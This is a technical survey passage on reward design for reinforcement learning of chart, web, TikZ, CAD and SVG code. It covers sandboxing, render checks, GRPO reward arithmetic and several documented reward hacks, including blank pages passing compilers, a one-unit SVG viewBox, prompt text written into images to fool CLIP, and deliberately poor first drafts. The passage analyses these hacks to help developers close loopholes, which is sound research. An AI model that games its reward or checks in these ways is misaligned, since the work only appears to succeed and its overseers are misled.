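The execution reward in *ChartEditor* is 1 if the extracted program finishes without an error within 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. Each program runs in its own sandbox, a closed environment in which it can't affect other programs. Isolation also protects the reward, because a program could load and display the target image if the sandbox contained it.

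A time limit stops infinite loops, but it can also make the reward noisy. A chart that takes 25 seconds to draw on an idle machine may take 35 when hundreds of rollouts are running at once, so the same code sometimes gets 1 and sometimes 0. A developer should time the reference programs under full load and set the limit well above the slowest. Infrastructure failures need separate treatment. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of zero when the judge's reply is missing or unreadable, so a good page can get the lowest possible judge score because of a fault elsewhere. Retrying the call or leaving that rollout out of the group would be better.

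For TikZ diagrams, *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) tries three LaTeX compilers (pdfLaTeX, LuaLaTeX and XeLaTeX), with a 30-second limit on compilation. Some correct documents compile under only one of them, so a check with a single compiler would reject some correct code. The pipeline disables shell escape, which lets a LaTeX document run system commands. It then converts the result to an image at 150 dots per inch and resizes it to 448 by 448 pixels. Resizing is worth checking in any pipeline because it can make small labels unreadable, and no fidelity score can then measure whether they are correct.

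Web pages are harder to run consistently than charts, because they load outside files, move and respond to time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, describe their renderer in unusual detail. It is a headless version of Chromium, meaning a browser without a visible window, with these restrictions:

- The page has no access to the network or the file system, and the renderer blocks requests to any address that isn't on an approved list.
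- Local copies replace external fonts and images.
- Timers and animations use fixed random seeds.
- The renderer blocks functions that open windows, show pop-up messages, read the clipboard or run text as code.
- Every page has a time limit.
- A security policy forbids scripts from other sites and scripts written directly into the page.

The fonts and timers are fixed so that the same code produces the same picture every time. This matters especially with GRPO, which can magnify a small difference in font rendering into a large advantage.

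The ban on inline scripts could cause false failures. A policy that produces a single HTML file normally puts its JavaScript inside that file. If the renderer applied the ban literally, those scripts would never run, and the judge would score a game or interactive chart that didn't work. Anyone copying this configuration should first test it on interactive pages that are known to work.

### Confirming that there is a picture

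A program can finish without an error and draw nothing. For example, a Python file that only imports Matplotlib would earn the *ChartEditor* execution reward, which depends only on whether the program finishes. The render check therefore has to find an image file or a screenshot and inspect its contents.

Li and colleagues take a full-page screenshot after the page loads, then two more at one-second intervals. The judge receives all three together, so it can detect movement. Full-page capture includes content further down the page, which a screenshot of a fixed window would miss. If any screenshot is invalid, for example because rendering failed or timed out, the reward is zero. But a screenshot of a plain white page counts as valid, so the judge has to detect that the page is empty.

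The clearest documented case of a policy exploiting this gap comes from Yang and colleagues. They trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces. Their render check converted the code to HTML and took a screenshot. If either step failed, the app counted as failing to compile. In one experiment, the reward came only from the compiler and a linter, a program that looks for suspicious code without running it. The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but visual quality, judged by a vision-language model, stagnated.

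One of the apps was supposed to help farmers plan crop rotation. Its code began sensibly, with a heading and two labelled input fields, but then had two attributes with no closing quotation mark and a string of repeated, meaningless words. The code passed the compiler, the linter and the bundler, which packages it for the browser, but the browser displayed a blank page.

Yang and colleagues removed the exploit by adding a language model that reads the source code and grades whether it does the task. They conclude that such a judge is necessary and that a screenshot judge is optional. They didn't try the simpler alternative of checking whether the screenshot is blank. This check needs no extra model call and would have rejected the crop-rotation app. It probably wouldn't have been enough by itself, because a page with only a heading and two input fields isn't blank, and the same reward would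 have given the policy no incentive to add more.

The simplest blank test counts the pixels that differ from the background colour. The threshold should come from real examples, since a minimalist page or a chart with one thin line has very few such pixels. Running the test on all the reference pictures shows whether it would reject any of them. The test misses Matplotlib charts that have axes and tick marks but no data. Counting the bars, lines or points in the drawing would catch these.

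Incomplete pictures need rules specific to the task. *CommerceVibe* rejects a page that is empty, lacks a required product image or leaves out too much of the product. It also applies a smaller penalty when most of the text is missing, because its other text checks cover overflow and overlap, which an advertisement without text can't have. *WebGen-R1* has a similar weakness in a minor reward term, which gives 1 to a site that produces no error messages, and an empty page can easily meet that condition.

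Another option is to let the judge decide. Under the rubric in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge compares screenshots from before and after an action. It must give a score of 0 out of 100 when the images are blank, corrupted or missing essential content, and a score from 1 to 39 for problems such as broken rendering. This handles cases that are hard to express in code, but it makes the blank test only as reliable as the judge, so a pixel test should still come first.

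The timing of the screenshot affects both kinds of test. Many pages fade in or show a loading symbol, so rejecting pages whose first screenshot is blank would penalize them. Requiring visible content in the last screenshot is more reasonable.

Finally, the pipeline passes the picture to the fidelity score. A visual judge should generally get the picture without the code, because it may otherwise give credit for a feature that appears in the code but not on the screen. Yang and colleagues withheld the code from their screenshot judge for this reason. When they also asked the judge to identify the faulty lines and showed it the code and the screenshot in the same call, the share of apps that compiled fell by 24 percentage points from its peak. It fell by only 2 points when the judge scored the screenshot before seeing the code. The size of the effect is uncertain because each setting had a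 single training run and the weight of the judge's line-by-line penalties also mattered.

### What happened to validity during training

The share of valid outputs usually rises in these training runs, often by a lot. Determining how much of the rise comes from the checks is much harder.

In *ReLook*, about 40% of pages rendered at the start of training and about 80% at the end. During the same run, the prompt told the policy to write code that a browser could execute. The policy also received a visual score, a penalty for outputs longer than 12,000 tokens and written feedback from the judge on its drafts. A KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point, and training accepted only revisions that improved on the best earlier attempt. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the prompt in one passage, and to the prompt together with the zero reward in another.

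In Li and colleagues' ablation, the untrained model scored 21.59 on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Training with the visual reward alone raised this to 24.89, and adding the zero-reward rule raised it to 25.84. They write that the rule prevents reward hacking, but they measured only the benchmark score. Since the benchmark gives zero to pages without a valid screenshot, the extra point may have come only from more pages rendering.

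*ChartEditor* has the most useful comparison because it varied the reward terms separately. The fidelity term compares the objects that the policy's program draws with those in the reference chart. As before, the last column corrects for crashes by dividing the average score by the share of programs that ran.

| Reward terms | Programs that ran | Average score | Score for programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
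| Format | 66.3% | 50.8 | 77 |
| Format and execution | 73.8% | 52.9 | 72 |
| Execution and fidelity | 75.3% | 57.2 | 76 |
| All three | 76.8% | 58.1 | 76 |

The paper gives an average of 54.6 for the second row, but its four component scores average 52.9.

Adding the execution reward to the format reward raised the share of programs that ran by 7.5 percentage points, but the charts got no better. Even before the correction, the text score fell slightly from 47.6 to 46.5 and the colour score from 54.3 to 53.7. With the other two rewards in place, the format reward raised the share of programs that ran by only 1.5 points, as expected, since a program that the parser can't extract can't run either.

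Supervised training before reinforcement learning mattered more than any of these terms. Without it, 47.2% of programs ran at the end of training, compared with 76.8% for the full method. The figure was 45.8% before either kind of training, so reinforcement learning alone hardly raised it. Starting with simple charts and single instructions raised the share from 73.6% to 76.8%.

The results from *WebGen-R1* are even more striking. Its supervised stage used only 600 example websites.

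| Training | Sites that rendered | Sites that passed the functional tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.56% | 1.59% |
| Supervised only | 30.69% | 20.08% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.82% | 18.23% |
| Both | 95.89% | 29.21% |

Both reinforcement learning runs used the same checks, but one ended with 27% of sites rendering and the other with 96%. The starting rate can't explain the difference, because it was about 31% in both runs. Perhaps the examples taught the policy a sound way to organise a site, which reinforcement learning could then make reliable. The exact rates may leave out some sites, because the benchmark has 101 tasks and no whole number of sites out of 101 gives 95.89%.

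In *Learning Only with Images*, Chen and colleagues report a smaller but still large rise for their method, RRVF. On the chart benchmark Plot2Code, which the policy hadn't trained on, the share of programs that ran rose from 70.46% to 96.21%. The check had a lot of influence here because the heavily weighted format term also penalised code that didn't run. But the policy also earned a reward for each successful use of the rendering tool, received feedback over up to four attempts and had the preparatory training described above, and no experiment separates the effects of these causes.

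Text accuracy in the charts that ran fell at the same time, from 50.81 to 41.46. Both this drop and the lower GPT-4o rating could come from harder charts that used to crash and now run. Of 132 charts, 93 ran before training and 127 afterwards. If the original 93 all still ran and kept their average text score, the 34 new ones would have to average about 16 to produce the overall fall. That is very low, so the text in charts that already ran probably got worse too. For the GPT-4o rating, the same calculation requires the new charts to average about 4.0, against 4.82 for the original ones, which is believable.

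Validity can also fall during training if crashing helps the policy earn reward. *MM-ReCoder* lets the policy revise its program after seeing the result. In one experiment, the policy earned a bonus when the second version scored higher than the first, and the quality of the first version didn't otherwise count. With the bonus, 64.5% of first versions ran, compared with 91.8% without it, because a bad first version made the bonus easier to earn. Of the second versions, 96.0% ran, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

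### What a pass proves

If an output passes all these checks, its code ran within the time limit on one renderer and produced a picture that wasn't empty, but the picture may still be incorrect. A bar chart with every value wrong passes, and so does the SVG with a canvas one unit wide that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

A website has to work as well as look right, and a picture of it doesn't show whether its buttons work. About 96% of the *WebGen-R1* sites rendered, but only 29% passed the functional tests, in which another program clicked buttons, filled in forms and moved between pages.

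*WebVibe* extends the checks to cover this. Its render check requires a complete page that starts without errors and shows visible content. A program then clicks the links and controls that the task calls for. A link passes if it opens the correct page with the expected heading and the Back button returns to the previous page. A control such as a filter passes if the main content visibly changes and the right items appear or disappear. Without the second condition, a filter that hid the wrong items would pass. Highlighting the clicked button does not count as a change.

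These tests are possible because *WebVibe* generates its training tasks from websites with working links and controls, so the correct result of each click is known. A screenshot of someone else's website doesn't include that information.

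## Combining validity and fidelity into one reward

GRPO needs a single reward for each rollout, but the pipeline produces at least two measurements: whether the program rendered and how closely the picture matches the target. The formula that combines them determines how a crash ranks against a bad picture and how much of the training signal is left to distinguish a good picture from a slightly better one.

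For rollout $i$, let $v_i$ be 1 if the render check passes and 0 if it fails, and let $f_i$ be the fidelity score, from 0 to 1.

### The formulas in use

Liu and colleagues add a fixed bonus for rendering to the score from Visual-ERM:

$$r_i = v_i + v_i f_i$$

A crash earns 0 and a rendered picture earns between 1 and 2.

Li and colleagues use a gate with no bonus, and then multiply by a length factor $\ell_i$:

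$$r_i = v_i\, f_i\, \ell_i$$

The length factor, which is meant to discourage repetition, is 1 up to 12,000 tokens, falls linearly to 0 at 14,000, and stays at 0 beyond that. A page with a visual score of 0.8 and a length of 13,000 tokens therefore gets a reward of 0.4. Because the factors are multiplied, a blank page with a visual score of 0 gets no reward for being short, whereas it would if brevity were a separate bonus. The drawback is that any factor at zero makes the whole reward zero, so an excellent page of 14,001 tokens gets the same reward as a crash.

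*MM-ReCoder* uses a weighted sum of a format reward $F_i$, a rule-based reward and a judge's score:

$$r_i = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,F_i + \alpha\, R^{\mathrm{rule}}_i + \beta\, R^{\mathrm{judge}}_i$$

With the format weight at 0.1, a program that crashes still collects 0.1 if its layout is right.

A fourth design mixes all of these. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the SFT Plateau*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write chart code with a method they call Multimodal Structured Reinforcement Learning (MSRL). Its reward is

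$$r_i = w_t R^{\mathrm{text}}_i + w_v R^{\mathrm{vis}}_i + w_e R^{\mathrm{exec}}_i$$

The execution reward is 1 if the code runs. The visual reward is a judge's score, or 0 if the code produces no picture. This gate applies only to the visual reward, and the execution reward acts as a bonus. The text reward compares the code with the reference code, so a program that crashes may still earn it.

The weights matter because a program that crashes can still earn the text reward. In the second stage of training all three weights are 0.5, so a working program earns at least 0.5 and a crash at most 0.5. In the first stage the weights are 1, 0 and 0.5, so a program with perfect text that crashes could earn 1.0, while a working program with a text score of 0.4 earns 0.9. Ma and colleagues don't report this happening, and programs that are correct in every detail but crash are probably rare. Still,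 with any weighted sum, it takes only a minute to check that the most a failed rollout can earn is less than the least a working one can earn.

### What a bonus does inside a group

The gate and the bonus are the same formula with different values of $b$:

$$r_i = v_i\,(b + f_i)$$

With $b=0$ it is a gate, and with $b=1$ it is the reward that Liu and colleagues use. Under GRPO there are three cases.

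If every rollout renders, the bonus cancels out of the advantage. With $\bar f$ for the mean fidelity,

$$r_i - \bar r = (b+f_i)-(b+\bar f) = f_i-\bar f$$

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so the gate and the bonus give identical advantages.

If no rollout renders, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage.

The bonus therefore acts only in mixed groups. There, the difference in reward between a rendered picture and a crash is $b+f_i$, while the difference between two rendered pictures is still $f_i-f_j$. GRPO divides both by a standard deviation that grows with $b$. Take a group of four in which three programs render with fidelities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 and the fourth crashes:

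| Reward | Fidelity 0.9 | Fidelity 0.7 | Fidelity 0.1 | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate ($b=0$) | 1.24 | 0.72 | −0.85 | −1.11 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.73 | −0.37 | −1.46 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.98 | 0.71 | −0.10 | −1.59 |
| Very large bonus | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

A bonus of 1 penalizes the crash more than the gate does, as intended. But it barely penalizes the chart with a fidelity of 0.1, and it shrinks the gap between the two best charts from 0.52 to 0.27. With a very large bonus, the reward effectively measures only whether a chart renders.

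The gap shrinks because of the division. If the developer only subtracts the mean, as Rodriguez and colleagues do, the two best charts stay 0.2 apart whatever the size of the bonus. The poor chart still rises from −0.33 to −0.08.

With more crashes in the group, the bonus can give a poor chart a positive advantage. Suppose two programs crash and the other two have fidelities of 0.9 and 0.1. Under the gate, the poor chart gets an advantage of −0.40, so the policy becomes less likely to write it. With a bonus of 1, it gets +0.44, so the policy becomes more likely to write it. This may be acceptable for a while, since a policy that mostly crashes needs to learn to render first. But if an almost empty chart renders more reliably than a full one, the bonus pushes the policy toward almost empty charts when the policy is weakest.

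How long this lasts depends on how often groups are mixed. For groups of eight, and assuming that every rollout has the same independent chance of rendering, the shares are:

| Chance of rendering | No rollout renders | Mixed | All render |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| 82% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 98% | 0.0% | 14.9% | 85.1% |

The 40% row is about where Li and colleagues' pages started, and the 82% row matches Liu and colleagues' untrained chart model. Real groups are less mixed than the table suggests, because crashes cluster on difficult images. At a render rate of 98%, the bonus affects fewer than one group in six, so the choice between gate and bonus probably won't matter much to a developer who starts from a good supervised checkpoint. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the run with the bonus finished only slightly ahead.

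The same arithmetic applies to the format term in *MM-ReCoder*. Once every rollout has the right format, the term cancels and the division removes the overall scale of what remains, so only the ratio of the other two weights matters.

Even that ratio has no effect in groups where all the charts get the same score on the rules. Differences in the judge's score then produce the same advantages at a weight of 0.1 as at 0.9. This is likely one reason *MM-ReCoder* found that a judge weight of 0.1 worked almost as well as larger ones. A small weight is therefore poor protection against a bad reward term, because that term alone determines the advantages whenever the others are tied.

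### Where zero sits on the scale

A gate gives crashes a reward of zero, which works only if every rendered picture scores above zero. Two of the fidelity scores in use can give a rendered picture zero or less.

Visual-ERM scores each output against the worst one in the batch, which therefore gets a fidelity of about 0. Without a bonus for valid outputs, a program that crashes gets the same score. Suppose three rendered charts have severity totals of 2, 6 and 12, where 12 is the highest in the batch, and a fourth program crashes. The charts get fidelities of 0.83, 0.50 and 0, and the crash also gets 0.

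| Reward | Severity 2 | Severity 6 | Severity 12 | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 1.41 | 0.47 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| With a bonus of 1 | 1.08 | 0.60 | −0.12 | −1.57 |

Without the bonus, this group provides no training signal that favours a bad chart over no chart. Using the normalisation without the bonus therefore loses this distinction. Liu and colleagues describe the normalisation as part of the version with the bonus, where it is meant to bring the two terms to comparable scales.

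How much the bonus outweighs fidelity in a mixed group depends on the worst output in the batch, which may come from a different image. If the batch contains one very bad output with a severity total of 40, the first two charts score 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 0.83 and 0.50. The difference between them shrinks from 0.33 to 0.10, while the bonus stays at 1. A fixed divisor, such as a high percentile of the severity totals measured before training, would avoid this dependence.

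The pixel reward of Rodriguez and colleagues has a different problem, because it runs from −1 to 1. They scale both images to zero mean and unit variance, take the mean squared difference and subtract it from 1. For images scaled this way, the result is

$$R_{\mathrm{img}} = 2\rho - 1$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two images' pixels. A picture unrelated to the target scores −1, and anything with a correlation below 0.5 scores less than zero. If a pipeline combined this reward with a zero for crashes, a policy facing a hard image would do better to crash than to draw badly. A crash has to score −1 or lower here, or the developer has to rescale the reward first. A canvas of one uniform colour needs its own rule too, because its variance is zero and the formula is undefined.

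### When nothing renders

No choice of $b$ helps when every program in a group crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate can make rewards sparse early in training, so their prompts ask for code that a browser can run.

More rollouts per group help somewhat. If 1% of attempts render, a group of eight contains at least one success 8% of the time, and a group of 64 does 47% of the time. Partial credit for earlier steps also helps, because a format term can still separate a complete program from one that breaks off halfway. But this credit trains the policy only up to the next step it fails.

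Supervised training is the usual remedy. Rodriguez and colleagues show how much it contributes by comparing results with and without it. Lower pixel error and higher DINO similarity are better.

| Training | Pixel error | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.10 | 78.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.23 | 81.1 |
| Supervised only | 8.60 | 93.0 |
| Both | 4.42 | 96.1 |

Reinforcement learning alone reduced the error by more than a third, but its signal was too weak to replace the examples. Even when some of the 64 attempts render, the best one is still a bad drawing to learn from.

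A supervised stage isn't always necessary. The same researchers trained Qwen3-8B directly to draw from text requests, with no examples of SVG code, and it learned to produce recognisable pictures. A 3-billion-parameter model didn't benefit from the same training. Success seems to depend on whether the model already writes usable SVG some of the time.

Ma and colleagues ran the equivalent comparison on charts, using only the text and execution rewards.

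| Training | Programs that ran | Low-level score (rules) | High-level score (model's rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 93.8% | 65.6 | 62.3 |
| Supervised only | 93.2% | 73.0 | 77.6 |
| Both | 97.0% | 78.1 | 82.7 |

The second and third rows show that models with equal validity can differ in fidelity. The two models' programs ran equally often, but the model with supervised training scored 7 points higher on chart elements and 15 points higher on the overall picture. An execution reward can apparently teach a model to write programs that run without teaching it to draw the right chart. Even learning to write working programs isn't guaranteed, since reinforcement learning without examples barely changed the share of programs that ran in *ChartEditor*.

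### MSRL's two stages

Ma and colleagues built 3 million pairs of charts and code from tables in research papers, but supervised training stopped improving the model after about 2 million pairs. They then trained the supervised model with reinforcement learning in two stages, using different reward weights in each.

The first stage uses 22,000 charts, and its reward consists of the text comparison and the execution reward. Data values, matched within a 5% tolerance, make up 40% of the text score, chart type makes up 30%, and layout, titles and labels make up the rest. Converting all programs to one standard form before the comparison keeps differences in coding style from affecting the score.

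The second stage uses up to 11,000 further charts and adds the visual reward. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares the rendered chart with the original on type, layout, text, data, style and clarity. The visual reward comes second because rendering every chart and running a 72-billion-parameter judge takes far longer than comparing code.

| Reward | Charts used | Programs that ran | Low-level score | High-level score | GPU hours |
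|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 93.2% | 73.0 | 77.6 | – |
| Text | 22,000 | 97.0% | 78.1 | 82.7 | 240 |
| Visual | 22,000 | 97.4% | 79.1 | 84.0 | 1,344 |
| Text, then both | 22,000 + 5,500 | 96.5% | 78.6 | 83.8 | 576 |
| Text, then both | 22,000 + 11,000 | 97.5% | 79.5 | 83.8 | 912 |

The text stage produces most of the improvement and uses less than a fifth of the GPU time of visual training. Adding the visual reward afterwards raises each score by about one more point. Training on the visual reward from the start does about as well as the two stages together, so the reason to use two stages is to save GPU time.

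Differences of one point are hard to trust here. In a separate comparison of judges, Ma and colleagues report a second run with the same visual judge and no text rewards. It scored 77.8 and 81.9, compared with 79.1 and 84.0 for the first run. The second run may have used less data, but the gap is larger than most of the differences between the reward designs. The high-level score also favours the visual reward, because the judge's instructions follow the benchmark's rubric.

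The choice of fidelity score mattered at least as much as how it was combined with validity. In the same comparison, replacing the judge with DINOv2 similarity lowered the two scores to 75.5 and 79.8.

Staging could plausibly limit exploitation too, because the policy spends less time optimising against the learned judge and starts from charts that are already good. Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

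### Added terms against gated terms

Render and format terms at least reward conditions that a good picture must meet. Developers often also want terms for short code, tidy layout or useful revisions, and these can conflict with fidelity. If the reward simply sums all the terms, the policy can earn these extra rewards without getting the picture right.

The most detailed account of this failure concerns a text agent. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a model to answer questions by searching for documents. The main reward was F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Verma added a reward for grounding the answer in the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

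Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score climbed to about 0.50, while the average share of held-out questions answered exactly right fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent appeared to behave well, with grounding at about 88% and roughly one search per question. At step 1,302, the outputs became so long that they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

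Verma's diagnosis is that changing the weights wouldn't have helped, because each term paid out whether or not the answer was right. The replacement opens the extra terms only as the answer improves:

$$r = F_1 + g(F_1)\,A,\qquad g(F_1)=F_1\cdot\sigma(F_1)$$

Here $A$ is the weighted sum of the extra rewards and penalties, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The gate $g$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one.

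Verma reports that the gate stopped the exploit. In the ablations, however, the version without the gate did not collapse, though it got worse over time. A version with a fixed gate did worst of the variants that kept the extra terms. Training on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600, with the agent making far too many tool calls. So the extra terms helped, and performance also depended on how they entered the reward.

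Verma also argues that the gate must be smooth to keep the reward differentiable. That reason doesn't apply to GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. A smooth gate still helps because it gives partly correct answers different rewards, so fewer groups end in a tie.

None of this evidence is visual. It comes from one project with a small text model, and most of the ablation results are verbal verdicts instead of scores. Two differences matter for anyone who carries the idea over to rendered code:

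- F1 compares the answer with a known correct one. A learned fidelity score has gaps, and a gate controlled by that score opens for any output that exploits them. The gate stops the policy from earning the extra terms instead of fidelity. It does nothing about a picture that scores well for the wrong reasons.
- The formula gates penalties as well as rewards. An answer with an F1 of 0 pays nothing for malformed tool calls. With a large enough penalty, a perfect answer could even score below a wrong one. Penalties for broken output should stay outside the gate.

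The gate also brings back the problem of groups of rollouts that provide no learning signal. If fidelity is close to zero for almost every rollout, the gate stays closed and the extra terms have no effect. Verma recommends supervised training, partial credit or easier examples first.

Two visual projects had similar trouble with reward terms meant to encourage good revisions. In one, Li and colleagues first subtracted a penalty whenever a revised page scored lower than the previous version, but the policy avoided the penalty by revising less often. They replaced it with their rule of accepting only improved revisions, sampling again up to ten times when a revision falls short.

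In *MM-ReCoder*, the bonus for improving on the first draft taught the policy to write terrible first drafts, even though its weight was only 0.1. Here too, a change to the training procedure worked better than the bonus. In the first stage of training, all rollouts in a group start from the same first draft and the policy learns only from its revisions, so a bad first draft gives no rollout an advantage over the others. A second stage trains the policy on both drafts, without the bonus. The final charts scored 86.0 on the rule-based measure, compared with 84.3 for the run with the bonus.

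Neither project compared an added term with a gated version of the same term. Still, both results suggest asking, before adding a term, how a model could most easily earn it. For example, the easiest way to earn a bonus for tidy layout is to leave the canvas empty.

### Normalising each reward separately

Another proposal keeps the sum but changes the order of operations. Standard GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. A variant known as GDPO normalises each reward across the group first and adds the results. With $K$ rewards, the advantage of rollout $i$ before any further scaling is

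$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Normalising each reward separately prevents any reward from dominating just because its numbers are larger. It also preserves a distinction that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail checks. GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of +1 and −1 whether the better one passes one more check than the other or two more. Separate normalisation gives +1 and −1 in the first case and +2 and −2 in the second.

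Normalising the render check and the fidelity separately and rescaling the sum changes little in the earlier example with fidelities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 and one crash. The advantages are 1.00, 0.71, −0.15 and −1.57, almost the same as with a bonus of 1 for rendering. Separate normalisation also does nothing when all programs crash.

Normalising the rewards separately carries a serious risk when one of them is a learned score, because it can magnify noise. Suppose two charts have rule-based scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and judge's scores of 0.800 and 0.802. The sum of the scores clearly favours the first chart. If each score is normalised separately, the rule-based scores become +1 and −1, and the judge's scores become −1 and +1. With equal weights, both advantages are then zero, because the judge's difference of 0.002, which is probably noise, has cancelled the rule-based difference of 0.4.

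The experimental evidence here isn't visual either. Verma tried GDPO on text agents, and the chapter about it is titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". That failure is a reason not to make GDPO the default, though one attempt doesn't rule it out for charts or web pages.

A simpler way to keep one reward from dominating another is to set fixed weights before training. The developer can sample groups from the supervised checkpoint, measure how much each reward typically varies within a group, and choose weights that put the rewards on comparable scales on average. A judge whose scores differ by only 0.002 within a group still has almost no influence on that group when the other rewards differ clearly.

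## Closing loopholes found in rendered-code training

Rodriguez and colleagues describe three ways their policy exploited the reward while learning to write SVG, and what they changed to stop each one. Few other projects report their failures in this much detail. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Rendering Feedback (RLRF), uses common components, so other developers are likely to encounter the same problems.

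### What RLRF rewards

When the policy copies an image, its reward is a weighted sum of four kinds of term:

- The pixel term is the score from −1 to 1 described above, which depends on the correlation between the two pictures' pixels.
- The edge term first reduces both pictures to outlines with a Canny edge detector, a standard image-processing algorithm. It then thickens and blurs the outlines, so a line that is slightly out of place still earns partial credit.
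- The DreamSim term compares features from three image encoders. A variant does the same with the outlines.
- The length term compares the number of tokens in the program with the number in the reference program.

Rodriguez and colleagues write the DreamSim term as $1-2s$ and call $s$ a similarity, which would give the least similar picture the highest reward. The formula makes sense if $s$ is a distance, which is probably what they used, so its sign is worth checking before copying the term.

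For text requests, the reward comes from the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the picture, and from a vision-language judge's yes-or-no answer on whether the two match.

The image task used detailed training images whose reference code had more than 500 tokens. The 500 training steps took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs. The table gives results on the hard test set. VTracer is a conventional program that traces outlines.

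| Model | Pixel error | DINO similarity | Tokens compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.92 | 89.0 | 1,300 fewer |
| VTracer | 4.25 | 95.8 | 12,900 more |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervised | 8.60 | 93.0 | 2,800 more |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RLRF | 4.01 | 96.3 | 248 more |
| StarVector-1B, supervised | 4.60 | 96.0 | 800 more |
| StarVector-1B, RLRF | 3.46 | 98.0 | 127 more |

The trained 7B model matches the tracing program's accuracy with far less code. At test time, Rodriguez and colleagues sampled five programs per image and kept the one with the lowest pixel error, so a single attempt would do somewhat worse.

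The choice among these rewards made little difference. Training reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's error from 7.48 to 4.77 with the pixel term alone, 4.90 with DreamSim alone and 4.55 with the full mixture.

The gains carried over only partly to other kinds of drawing. On emoji, the 7B model's pixel error fell from 6.39 to 4.93, but SSIM, which was not in the reward, worsened from 81.9 to 73.9. On icons, both measures got worse, while DINO similarity improved. Rodriguez and colleagues blame thin black strokes, where a small shift causes a large pixel error.

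### A canvas one unit wide

An SVG file's viewBox attribute sets which part of the drawing plane the picture shows. The policy created the one-unit canvas described earlier by writing `viewBox="0 0 1 1"`. Because the pipeline shrank the target to match, nearly any drawing got a high score.

Rodriguez and colleagues now render every output at the size and aspect ratio of the target image. A tiny viewBox then works against the policy, because the renderer enlarges a one-unit corner of the drawing until it fills the picture. A rule against tiny viewBoxes would have been weaker, because if it rejected a canvas one unit wide, the policy could try two units, then three, and lose only a little of the benefit each time.

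The same fault can appear wherever the policy controls how the pipeline measures its output. A Matplotlib program sets its own figure size and resolution, a web page determines the height of a full-page screenshot, and a 3D program may place the camera. A developer can test for this by changing only one of these settings in a mediocre program and checking that the score doesn't rise.

Sometimes the pipeline ignores a property on purpose. *ConCAD* (Zhai, Cheng et al., 2026) trains a policy to write computer-aided design (CAD) programs, which build solid parts, from a single picture. Before measuring how much the generated solid overlaps the reference, it centres both, scales them to a common size and tries several rotations, keeping the best result. This is reasonable because a part's size can't be determined from one picture, but a bolt ten times too large gets the same overlap score as a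 correct one. A separate comparison of the code covers some numerical parameters and may catch some size errors, but anyone who needs exact dimensions should measure them directly.

### The prompt written into the picture

In the text-to-SVG runs, the policy used SVG's text element to write the exact prompt onto the canvas. CLIP responds to words inside a picture, so an image that contains the words "a red bicycle" can score well for that prompt even if it doesn't show a bicycle.

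To close this loophole, Rodriguez and colleagues added a vision-language judge to the reward and, before rendering, removed text elements that encode the prompt. They don't report how often the exploit appeared before or after these changes.

*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) takes a harsher approach to the same problem. Its parser gives a reward of zero to any program containing one of the three SVG tags that produce text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained under this ban still learned to draw what the prompts asked for. When another model answered questions about the content of its pictures, the share of correct answers rose from 0.325 to 0.596.

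Stripping and rejecting have different side effects under GRPO:

- Stripping makes the text worthless but costs the policy nothing, so the policy has little reason to stop writing it. Unless the developer also strips the text from the finished model's output, users will see words that the reward never covered.
- Rejecting teaches the policy to stop. But one stray label then costs an excellent drawing its whole reward, and if every rollout in a group contains text, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing.

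A policy can still draw the letters as ordinary curves, because both repairs check only for tags. Running text recognition on the rendered picture would catch many of these cases.

Adding a judge doesn't necessarily stop the exploitation either. Ran and colleagues tried a version of their rubric with stricter, more structural criteria, no items for style, and a fixed item that penalised text hints. The policy still wrote the requested word into its drawings more and more often, as a stylised label. On illustrations, the policy trained with this version scored 0.536 on a general rubric, compared with 0.693 for the standard method and 0.432 for the untrained model.

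The penalty may have failed because it was only one of six items in a weighted average. With equal weights, losing that item entirely lowers the reward by a sixth of its maximum, so writing the word still increases the total if it raises the other five items by more than 0.2 each on average. A policy that optimises the total will then write the word despite the penalty. Setting the whole reward to zero would remove that trade-off, but the judge would have to recognise forbidden text reliably.

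### What a text ban costs

Banning text elements does little harm when the pictures need no words. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* removed text-centred drawings from its training data. It also dropped requests containing words such as "label", "number", "logo" and "sign" from its own test set of objects. Another of its tests still includes stop signs and clocks, which the policy has to draw without text elements.

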